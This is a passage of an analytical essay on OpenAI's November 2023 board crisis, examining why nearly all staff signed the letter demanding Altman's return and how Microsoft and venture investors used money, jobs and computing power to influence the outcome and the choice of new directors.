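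The main difficulty for the legitimacy argument is that the structure was meant to restrain the people who revolted. The founders gave the nonprofit control so that commercial pressure could not override the mission, and in Platformer's words the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development". Investors and employees had signed papers accepting this. If their revolt counts as a check on the board, they get to decide when the board may restrain them. The more than 700 people who signed the letter had no mandate from humanity either, and many of them had money at stake.

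The directors were also under some outside supervision, because state attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's later restructuring, described the public as the charity's beneficiaries, to whom its directors owed a "special fiduciary duty". In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached an agreement with OpenAI that kept the nonprofit in control after the restructuring, as the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* recounts. But such supervision takes months, and it is aimed at breaches of duty rather than poor judgement by directors who meet their duties. In November 2023 nobody with legal authority over the board could have overruled a merely bad decision between Friday and Tuesday.

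Having a duty to the mission does not show that the directors were serving it. Toner argued that destroying OpenAI *could* be consistent with the mission. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be, "but at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". They agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether OpenAI under Altman was bad enough for it to apply. The board never argued that question in public. An ordinary board can rely on the shareholders who elected it, but these directors could win trust only through their reasons, so their silence hurt them more.

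### What supporters of oversight would do differently

It is easy to claim to support oversight but oppose this particular firing. Altman himself had endorsed the board's power to fire him. The claim is also hard to disprove, because every real dismissal has some flaw that an opponent of all checks can point to. People's actions are more informative than their statements, and people with different objections would be expected to act differently.

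| | Someone who objects to the procedure | Someone who objects to unaccountable directors | Someone who objects to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand during the dispute | Reasons, an inquiry, more time | Directors whom outsiders can remove | The chief executive's return, whatever the reasons |
| Response to good evidence of misconduct | Drops the threat to leave | Wants an accountable body to judge it | Keeps the threat |
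| Board accepted afterwards | Any competent one | One that answers to somebody | One the chief executive is comfortable with |
| Response to a later check that costs them money | Accepts it if it is well run | Accepts it if the overseers are accountable | Finds a new objection |

Shear asked for evidence and threatened to leave if he did not get it, as someone with a procedural objection would. The letter's signatories went further and demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman before any inquiry had taken place. How they would have responded to good evidence is unknown, because the board never gave them any.

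The settlement is evidence that the legitimacy argument did not motivate the staff. They went back to work even though the new board still chose its own members and neither employees nor investors gained a vote. They apparently did not mind unaccountable directors as long as they found those particular directors acceptable. The argument could still justify what they did, even if few of them had it in mind.

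Some people, such as Mira Murati and Sutskever, do not fit the table because they backed Altman's return for fear that OpenAI would collapse. Murati did so despite concerns about his leadership, which she described in testimony reported by 凤凰网科技. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Sutskever told the court his reversal was "a Hail Mary". Outsiders cannot distinguish support based on this fear from opposition to oversight, and neither the procedural nor the legitimacy argument accounts for it.

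Investors' behaviour is harder to read charitably. When Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors, he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reported from the trial. He stressed that the board could have ignored him. His recorded objection was about competition, not about whether either candidate would have stood up to Altman. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional for-profit company, according to Fortune (2026). That fits a wish for directors who are accountable to investors just as well as a belief that directors should be accountable. Investors backing an overseer with the power to reduce their returns would be better evidence of support for oversight.

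Some employees have done something closer to that. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a warning about the dangers of advanced AI that current and former staff of the two companies published in June 2024. Former OpenAI employees also joined the appeal to the attorneys general to preserve nonprofit control, according to Fortune. But these people chose to speak, and those who had left had no job at OpenAI to lose. We would learn far more about the 747 who signed in 2023 if current employees with valuable shares backed a restriction on a chief executive they like.

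## Why nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter

The 747 signatures are the most quoted fact about the crisis. Bret Taylor relied on them in his response to Helen Toner's interview, and so do people who think staff will punish any check on a chief executive. The signatures show that almost everyone at OpenAI was willing to sign a particular letter on a particular Monday. Their reasons are harder to establish. Without a private poll of the signatories, the evidence is the letter itself, a few named accounts, some anonymous interviews and what the staff stood to gain or lose.

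### What the staff wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the letter in full. The staff objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", which they said had jeopardised the company's work, but not to the board's power to dismiss a chief executive. They also said that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", had negotiated in bad faith with its executives, and had acted against the company's interests by replacing Mira Murati as interim chief executive.

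The signatories wanted all the current directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Greg Brockman. Hurd had left the board months earlier.

The threat was less definite than most summaries of it. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft unit under Altman and Brockman, but two sentences later they promised, "We will take this step imminently, unless" the board met their demands. Because the first wording left the choice open, an employee could sign without having decided to leave. The staff also stayed despite getting less than they had demanded. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat on the board, and Hurd did not return to it.

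The staff complained that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. According to later testimony, Ilya Sutskever had written the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and Murati had supplied most or all of its screenshots. Both signed the letter, Murati first according to Fortune (2023), so at least two signatories knew that written evidence existed. The complaint could still be true, since the directors may not have shown any of it to the executives who asked. But hundreds of people signed without knowing about the memo that two of the most senior signatories had helped produce.

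### From about 500 names to 747

Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because reporters took the count at different hours of Monday 20 November, while people were still signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the initial number at around 500 and reproduced a post by the journalist Kara Swisher that gave it as 505 out of 700. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported that ABC News had then obtained a copy with nearly 600 names. The Decoder (2023) recorded later totals posted by two employees, about 650 from Lilian Weng and 730 from Will Depue. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 the next day, but that figure was probably already out of date, because The Irish Times put the total at 747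 by the end of Monday.

Swisher's post reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700, or 72%. Other reports put the workforce at about 770, which lowers that share to 66%. Using 770 as the total, the share of staff who had signed rose from about two thirds in the morning to 97% at night.

None of these totals has been audited. The Associated Press (2023) had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, and the figure of 747 came from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. An error of ten or twenty names would not change the conclusion that nearly all staff signed. It would matter more for the number who did not sign, since 770 minus 747 leaves only 23 people, and some of those may have been on leave or ill rather than opposed.

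### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held rights to a share of the company's future profits. Because OpenAI was private, they could not sell these rights on a stock exchange and depended on occasional tender offers, in which investors buy from existing holders. One was nearly ready in November 2023, with Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture capital firm, set to lead a group of buyers at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

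The Thrive-led group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees or other investors, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If all $1 billion had gone to the 770 current employees, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower because former employees also planned to sell, but the sums were still large enough to affect how people behaved.

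Altman's removal put this sale in doubt within a day. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell said they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, which quoted no one from Thrive. That night the outlet added that the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear instead of Altman. The sale was back on after Altman returned, which CNBC (2023) reported had "cleared the way" for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale closed in February 2024, later than planned.

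These reports describe a sale that was unlikely to survive without Altman, but not a formal condition. According to a later account, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, Thrive put its planned investment on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if he returned. Whether there was a formal condition matters little for the staff's motives, because people who had planned to sell already believed on Saturday that their money depended on who ran the company.

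The sale was only part of what employees could lose. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a few days after the crisis. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of those interviews, reports that salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million spread over four years. An employee halfway through those four years would have had $1 million of vested equity and $1 million still to vest, and a collapse of the company would have wiped out both. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

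That remark is the most direct evidence for the financial motive, because the speaker's low opinion of Altman rules out loyalty. But it comes from one anonymous person and was reported second-hand.

The tender offer alone cannot explain why 97% of staff signed, because recent hires had little or nothing to sell yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023, had not reached his "cliff", the date on which the first part of his equity would become his, when OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. Employees who had not reached their cliff could not have sold in the tender, although its price affected the value of their unvested equity. The broader explanation that staff wanted to protect the company's value applies to many more of the signatories.

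The explanation that staff signed to save their equity fits badly with their threat to leave for Microsoft, which would have meant giving that equity up. According to Sohail, Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee thought it unlikely to compensate them for lost equity. A former employee called the move to Microsoft a bluff, and a current one said nobody wanted to work there because it was the slowest of the large technology companies. The interviews took place after the staff had won, when it was easy to say that they had never meant to leave. Still, signatories who cared more about money had more reason to want the threat to work and less reason to carry it out.

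Money also does little to explain why any one employee signed. A single signature among hundreds hardly changed the chance that Altman would return, and if he did, those who had not signed would keep their equity too. Even an employee with $2 million at stake therefore had almost no financial reason to add the 700th name. Some other reason must explain why so few people left the signing to their colleagues.

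### Loyalty, fear for the company and the missing reasons

Altman had real support among the staff. Fortune described him as a popular chief executive whose employees were shocked to learn of his dismissal from the public announcement. On Saturday night most of them, including Murati, declared their support for him and Brockman on social media, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job and the letter did not yet exist, so the offer cannot have created this support, though it may have made people bolder. But the posts, like the letter, were public, and a colleague who kept quiet that night would have been noticeable.

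Many people said they signed to save the company. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote on the day he signed that the dispute was "not a civil war" and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". By Monday there was some reason to fear this. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI's customers were approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs, and an investor said that competitors were "crawling all over" the staff.

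This fear could reinforce itself, because OpenAI's survival depended largely on whether its employees stayed, and each employee had to guess what the others would do. Someone happy to work under Shear at an intact company might still have signed after hundreds of colleagues threatened to leave, because by then Altman's return looked like the only way to keep the company together. The letter also increased the risk of the collapse its signatories feared if the board refused to give in.

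Toner thinks that others encouraged staff to see only two possible outcomes, Altman's return on his own terms or the company's destruction. In her May 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, she pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither of these. She said that some employees were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, cared about their work or did not want to lose their jobs. Her account of these mixed motives deserves some weight, since a defeated director could more easily have said that the staff had been bought.

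The board's silence made all these motives stronger. The reason for the dismissal was unclear even to many people inside OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, published on the day of the letter. Without a clear reason, employees could not weigh Altman's conduct against the risk to the company.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published a book on Altman in 2025. According to the blogger Zvi's summary of Hagey's account in *OpenAI #12*, the directors did not tell even Murati, the person they most needed, why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him. They kept quiet largely to protect her, because so much of their information had come from her. Murati then turned against the board, and the employees backed Altman. Zvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, points out that protecting Murati does not explain why the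 directors could not talk to her. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's work, the directors failed to persuade either the executives or the employees.

It is hard to know how many employees would have declined to sign if the board had given good reasons for firing Altman. Sutskever signed even though he had written the memo. Someone who signed out of loyalty might have dismissed it as a collection of grievances, and someone who feared for the company might have believed it and signed anyway.

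### Pressure to sign

Aschenbrenner is one of the few people who have publicly explained why they did not sign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had refused "despite pressure to do so". Some of the employees Business Insider interviewed also said they had felt pressure. Neither account makes clear what the pressure was. It could have been anything from a friend asking why a name was missing to a manager hinting about an employee's future.

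Toner claimed that staff feared retaliation from Altman, which would be worse than peer pressure. In the same interview, she said this fear was badly underreported and made it very hard to object once colleagues began calling for his return.

She named no one, and she had an obvious interest in the claim because it makes the board look less isolated than it appeared. But Sutskever had already raised the possibility of retaliation before the removal, in a memo with a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The memo is weaker support than it seems, because he testified that he had not spoken to Diane Yoon, whom he named in it as having been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. It does show that at least one senior insider took the possibility of retaliation seriously before the letter was written.

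The evidence on whether people were punished for refusing to sign is mixed. Aschenbrenner said the two most senior people who refused were Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever. Leike kept his post until he resigned six months later. Aschenbrenner was dismissed. He told both Patel and Transformer (*OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*) that in the interview before his dismissal, a company lawyer asked whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". OpenAI told employees that it had dismissed him for leaking. By his account, the company also cited a memo on its poor security that he had shared with board members. Not signing was at most one of several reasons for his dismissal, and this is his side of the story. Employees who heard about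 the questions could still have concluded that someone was keeping track of who had signed.

But none of them could have known about these questions in November 2023, so fear at the time must have come from what people had already seen of Altman, or from the calculation that he would probably win. In the podcast interview *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (Greenberg, 2025), Toner called this a collective action problem, in which many people had bad things to say about a powerful person, but each was better off keeping quiet as long as they expected him to stay in power.

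How safe it seemed to criticize Altman depended on whether people expected him to return, and expectations changed quickly that weekend. After the board fired him on Friday afternoon, critics had little to fear from him, but by Saturday the press was reporting talks about his return. Openly supporting the board therefore looked safe for perhaps a day, and during that day the board gave its potential supporters no argument to repeat.

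### Why a public count overstates conviction

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a crowd can act almost unanimously even if many of its members would never have acted alone. In his threshold model, each person joins once a certain number of others, called the person's threshold, have joined. Someone with a threshold of zero acts whatever the others do, while someone with a threshold of 70 waits until 70 others have joined.

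Take an invented company with 100 employees and a letter that everyone can see.

| Employees | When they sign | Total signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Regardless of what others do | 40 |
| 30 | Once 40 people have signed | 70 |
| 27 | Once 70 people have signed | 97 |
| 3 | Never | 97 |

The letter ends up with 97 signatures, although only 40 people would have signed it unprompted. Suppose that one of those 40 has doubts and waits with the second group. Only 39 people sign at first, and the count stops there because everyone in the second group is waiting for a 40th signature, even though the other 99 employees have the same opinions as before.

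The two workforces differ only in how hesitant one person is, but an outsider comparing them would probably conclude that the first company's staff were furious with their board and the second company's staff were divided. Granovetter's main point about crowds was that the outcome is a poor guide to what the members wanted, because it depends so heavily on how their thresholds are spread.

An employee with a high threshold could still have signed sincerely. Threatening to quit alone is risky and achieves nothing, so even someone who badly wanted Altman back could sensibly have waited for others to sign. In the example, anywhere from 40 to 97 people might have wanted what the letter demanded, and the public count gives only the top of that range.

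Conditions at OpenAI suited this process. Employees posted running totals on social media, which news coverage repeated. Murati and several other executives were among the early signatories, so many employees probably saw their own boss's name before deciding whether to sign. Threatening to leave also became safer as the total rose, because Microsoft was unlikely to want one troublesome employee but might well hire 700.

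Between Swisher's post and the end of the day, 242 more people signed, or 31% of the staff. All of them could have known that most of their colleagues had already signed. They were not necessarily all followers, since the letter began circulating only that Monday and some of them had presumably been asleep, travelling or in meetings when the first 505 signed. The first 505 may not have acted independently either, but the reported counts can't settle this because they begin when two thirds of the company had already signed. It would have taken a secret ballot to find out whether people needed encouragement, because even a list of exact signing times would not show this.

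Some evidence also suggests that there was no large hidden faction that supported the board. Employees could speak to Business Insider anonymously, and some criticised Altman, but Sohail's summary of the interviews mentions nobody who wished the directors had won. Aschenbrenner, who resisted the pressure to sign, thought by Monday morning that the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much of the staff's trust. So the number of signatures may overstate how much the staff wanted Altman back far more than it overstates their low opinion of the board.

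### Sutskever's forecast and his change of side

Sutskever, the director who worked most closely with OpenAI's staff, had not expected them to react this way. During his deposition in October 2025, a lawyer read him a line from Hagey's reporting which said that he had expected the employees to cheer. He replied that he had expected them neither to cheer nor to "feel strongly either way", and he gave no reason when asked why.

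Sutskever made this mistake even though he had worked with the staff for years as chief scientist, probably in part because of how he gathered his evidence. He relied heavily on Murati, and testified that he had "fully believed" what she told him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several other people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had, and he never discussed it with the other directors. Asking the wider staff would have broken secrecy. The people he did hear from had complaints about Altman, so they were not representative of the company, where most people had none.

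He drew a similar lesson himself. Secondhand knowledge could be very useful, he testified, but it was "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever may also have been less wrong about the staff's private opinions than he seemed. An employee with no strong view of Altman on Friday could have signed on Monday because of the tender offer, because the company seemed to be collapsing, or because everyone else on the team had signed. Sutskever had predicted how employees would feel, but their private feelings did not bring down the board. He failed to anticipate how quickly people without strong feelings would join those who had them.

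Ilya Sutskever changed sides within three days. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. On Monday morning he wrote on social media that he deeply regretted his participation in the board's actions and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". He then signed the letter, which accused the board members, including him, of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and demanded that they resign. He did not say at the time that he would leave the board.

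Musk's lawyer tried to find out whether money had influenced Sutskever, who testified that on the Saturday he "was not concerned" about losing his equity. He refused, on his lawyer's instruction, to say how much it was worth. He was not a disinterested witness, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. But his explanation that he wanted to stop OpenAI from being destroyed is consistent with everything he is known to have done that weekend, including opposing a merger with Anthropic.

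Sutskever signed the letter even though he had told the directors in writing that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Employees with milder doubts could have signed it too.

### What follows for attitudes to oversight

Employees had to sign the whole letter or none of it. An employee who wanted the directors gone but thought an inquiry should come before Altman's return could not sign only the first part, and one who supported his return but would have stayed at OpenAI regardless could not leave out the threat to quit. The 97% figure therefore does not mean that 97% of employees supported each demand or would have left.

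The letter's wording on oversight is fairly mild. The staff asked for "a qualified board" and wanted two of the new directors to be independent. They did not say that a board should be unable to dismiss the chief executive. But endorsing boards in general is easy, and these demands would have left the next board weak. Aschenbrenner objected at the time that the letter did not call for an independent board, which he regarded as basic corporate governance. He was right, despite the request for two independent directors. The staff demanded that the board "reinstate" Altman and Brockman without saying whether that included their seats as directors. If it did, and nobody else joined, the new board would have had two insiders and two independents, and it could not have removed Altman unless he or Brockman voted for it.

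Few of the signatories are likely to have worked this out on a chaotic Monday, so their failure to ask for a stronger board is only weak evidence that they did not want one. It is better evidence of their priorities. Nearly all the staff chose getting Altman back quickly over finding out what he had done, though the board had given them no reason to choose otherwise.

On Monday night, the directors could reasonably have learned from the letter only that hardly anyone at OpenAI would defend them in public, and that even a researcher who refused to sign thought they should go. The later staff campaigns at OpenAI are more useful evidence about oversight itself, because employees then had to oppose some of the leaders they had brought back.

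## What Microsoft and the other investors did to bring Altman back

The staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Microsoft and OpenAI's venture capital investors had their own reasons to want Altman back. They had no vote on who ran the company and little say under their contracts, so they relied on their practical power over money, computing and jobs.

### What Microsoft's veto covered

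Microsoft's strongest contractual right was its veto over the "Major Decisions" described in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. GeekWire explains that these decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had together contributed more than half of the partnership's money, and that Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, acknowledged at trial that Microsoft's share later reached 98%. He also said Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, according to GeekWire.

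Microsoft could have used this veto to stop the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend. But the veto gave Microsoft no apparent way to undo the firing, because the reported examples of major decisions do not include the choice of chief executive. The newer contract in force by November 2023 was no more helpful. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it limited investors' votes to the usual financial protections and left strategy and management to a company that the nonprofit owned. In his deposition, Wetter described Microsoft's position as "Zero voting rights".

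The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. One likely reason it held back is that it feared a larger role on the board would anger regulators, as people familiar with its thinking said in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

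A Microsoft board seat might not have saved Altman. With a Microsoft director the board would have had seven members, and the four who fired Altman would still have been a majority. Under the bylaws filed in 2017, they could have removed the Microsoft director along with Altman and Brockman in writing, unless Microsoft's contract protected its appointee. But removing the largest investor's representative would have been much more hostile than failing to call Nadella. A Microsoft director could also have inspected the charity's books and questioned the other directors in the months before the crisis.

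### Why neither company could easily cut off the other

Microsoft's practical power was much greater than its legal rights. On the Sunday of the crisis, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the $13 billion it had promised. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and might not have survived without the rest of the money. It also trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and a worldwide shortage of AI chips made it hard to move elsewhere. If Microsoft had cut off the money or the computing power, OpenAI might have had a good legal claim, but Kahn argued that the damage would have come long before a court could act.

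However, cutting off OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft. Nadella testified that his company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", in part because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. GeekWire reports that in January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. Microsoft was also selling products built on OpenAI's models, so its customers would have suffered.

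It is unclear whether Microsoft ever threatened to withhold cloud computing from OpenAI. The idea comes from a Forbes report on the Saturday, quoted in TechYes' *More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023), which said "some investors" were considering a plan that combined "withheld cloud computing credits from Microsoft" with a revolt by senior researchers and a possible lawsuit. On the same day, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed" as an investor, according to The Edge Singapore. GeekWire's accounts of the messages between Microsoft's leaders and Altman mention no threat to cut off OpenAI's access to servers.

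OpenAI later complained to the UK regulator about Microsoft's hold over "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. The published decision redacts the inputs and the examples, so readers can't tell whether any of them concern November 2023. Whether or not Microsoft made a threat, the directors knew that it ran OpenAI's servers.

The two companies had different exposure to a collapse of OpenAI. Microsoft had a licence to use most of OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the court that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." But the licence did not cover the researchers who would build the next models. Microsoft had to hire them, or at least keep them away from its competitors.

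### The offer to hire everyone

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, asking if he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done. I have one idea," Nadella wrote. At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the firing, he forwarded a message from Smith, and Altman replied "kk". Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and would file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

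Microsoft kept its plan to hire Altman and Brockman private while Altman was still negotiating his return. Nadella announced it just before midnight on Sunday, after the board had chosen Emmett Shear. In a letter the next day, OpenAI staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed this publicly on Tuesday morning.

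Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That would have been about $32 million per employee if all 770 had come. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same testimony, up to $29 billion, or about $38 million per employee. Even the lower estimate was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

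The estimate covered pay and the unvested equity that employees would have left behind. The average of $32 million was far more than the typical grant employees described to Business Insider, which was worth about $2 million over four years. Long-serving staff with much larger stakes presumably accounted for most of the money. The $25 billion total equaled 29% of OpenAI's value at the planned tender offer price.

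These preparations suggest that Microsoft meant the offer seriously, even though some employees later called their own threat a bluff. Microsoft had lawyers working on the plan two days before the letter. It also had good reason to pay for the researchers, because if they had left for various competitors, it would have lost much of the $92 billion it hoped to earn and had to rebuild a research programme that it had largely outsourced.

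Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and "go to our competition". In court he said he had also been trying to reassure Microsoft's customers, and he summed up his aim as "We wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News.

I find this explanation convincing as far as it goes.

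Microsoft wanted to calm nerves before the stock market opened on Monday, which helps explain why it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff when it did. But the public offer also showed the board that employees could leave together without risk, and Helen Toner later testified that it made their threat to leave more credible. Microsoft could benefit from this effect without having intended it.

Tasha McCauley, another director, said in her deposition that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the old leadership. People Matters reports that Nadella denied demanding this. Both statements can be true, because a company in Microsoft's position could make its preference clear without demanding anything.

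### Scott's explanation of the firing

Microsoft's leaders already had a view of why the board had acted. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, evidently wanted a timeline and an explanation, and Scott emailed him both at 7:31 on Sunday morning. Nadella and Smith also received the email. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the opening from the court record in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* reprints the full text.

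Scott thought Ilya Sutskever had fallen out with Altman because OpenAI's researchers resented the computing power that went to products such as ChatGPT, and because Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, to lead the main research on new models. Scott wrote that Sutskever had had "a very, very hard time with this". He thought the other directors were too inexperienced to see through Sutskever's complaints. He described two of them as "effective altruism folks", after a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about the dangers of AI. He said the two would like unlimited money to study AGI but not to do anything with it.

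The email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed that weekend, but much weaker evidence of why the board acted. Scott called his account "our best understanding", had no part in the board's discussions, and was helping a colleague who had to deal with the press. He did not mention the only reason the board had given, Altman's lack of candour. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the independent directors had complaints of their own. Sutskever's rivalry with Pachocki may have played a part, but it cannot explain the independent directors' votes. The email may be where Nadella got the idea of "jealousies" that he mentioned in court.

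Scott also wrote that in "a normal company" an employee who disliked such decisions would appeal to the boss and then either accept the answer or quit. At OpenAI, the unhappy employee was also a director. Scott therefore saw the removal as a staff grievance that had reached the board only because the employee sat on it. Someone who believed that would want to replace a badly chosen board rather than respect its decision as a check on the chief executive.

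### Choosing the new directors

By Tuesday 21 November Altman was negotiating over who would replace the directors, and he consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message. The court released the thread with most of the names blacked out, then unredacted many of them during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire lists more than a dozen candidates, including these:

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives | Joined the board |
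|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott: "strong, strong no"; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott: "great" | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott: "Very reasonable" | No |
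| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him too risky | Yes, in November 2023 |

Nadella said in his defence that Altman's side had started the exchange, that the board could have ignored him, and that his objections were about competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he had suggested as directors had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

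The board was free to ignore him, but Altman was helping to negotiate the list, so a candidate he dropped after hearing from Microsoft might never have reached the directors. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". That description fits Greene and Gordon, but not Summers, who joined despite Smith's objection.

Smith worried that Summers would use a director's ordinary power over the chief executive unpredictably. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he told Altman, adding that Summers was smart "but so mercurial". By contrast, Greene and Gordon were unwelcome because they might favour a competitor. Altman also disliked the arrangement, but he wrote that he would accept it and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Microsoft's leaders accepted a board that was less safe for Altman than they wanted.

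Microsoft did not get a vote on the board either, and in July 2024 it gave up its right to a non-voting observer.

### The venture investors

OpenAI's other investors had far less leverage. Most of them, including Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, had invested through a $300 million purchase in April 2023 that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, explains that this entitled them to a share of future profits but gave them no control. They had bought from existing holders, so OpenAI was not waiting for further instalments they could withhold. They still had a lot to lose, because the roughly 1% of the company they had bought would have been worth almost $900 million on paper at the $86 billion valuation of the planned tender offer.

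Thrive and Sequoia were in touch with both Microsoft and Altman over the weekend, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. One person involved said the effort to bring Altman back had been under way "since the minute" the board fired him, and a leading investor was confident of getting rid of the board before the weekend was over. But the board withstood two days of pressure from the investors and OpenAI's own executives, and hired Shear on Sunday night. The directors gave way only after Microsoft's public offer and the staff letter, which suggests that the venture investors could not have won alone.

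Some of the firms also considered suing the directors. Tong, Hu and Godoy's *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* quotes law professors who thought their chances were poor. Investors who sue a board usually argue that the directors breached a duty to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the charity, so nobody was "in the seat of an injured investor", said Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska added that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might shield the directors further, because such companies can narrow the duties their managers owe. Even investors who got past these obstacles would have had "a weak case", he said, since courts give boards wide latitude over business decisions, including bad ones and decisions to fire "visionary founders".

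The investors also considered writing down the value of their OpenAI stakes to zero. This accounting entry would have taken no money from the company, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more. The South China Morning Post reported that the idea "seemed designed to pressure the board". It would have been an odd way to do so, because the investors would have had to report the loss to their own backers. The write-down might also have been accurate, since the stakes could well have been worthless if nearly all the staff had left.

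The venture firms had more influence through the staff and Altman than through the directors. They could pull out of the tender offer, which would have cost the staff money, and they could finance whatever Altman did next. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO* reported that, according to a CNBC source, Sequoia was ready to support whatever Altman and Brockman chose. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, publicly called for Altman's return but promised the firm's support wherever he went, according to The Edge Singapore. This support gave Altman an alternative to Microsoft if he didn't return to OpenAI.

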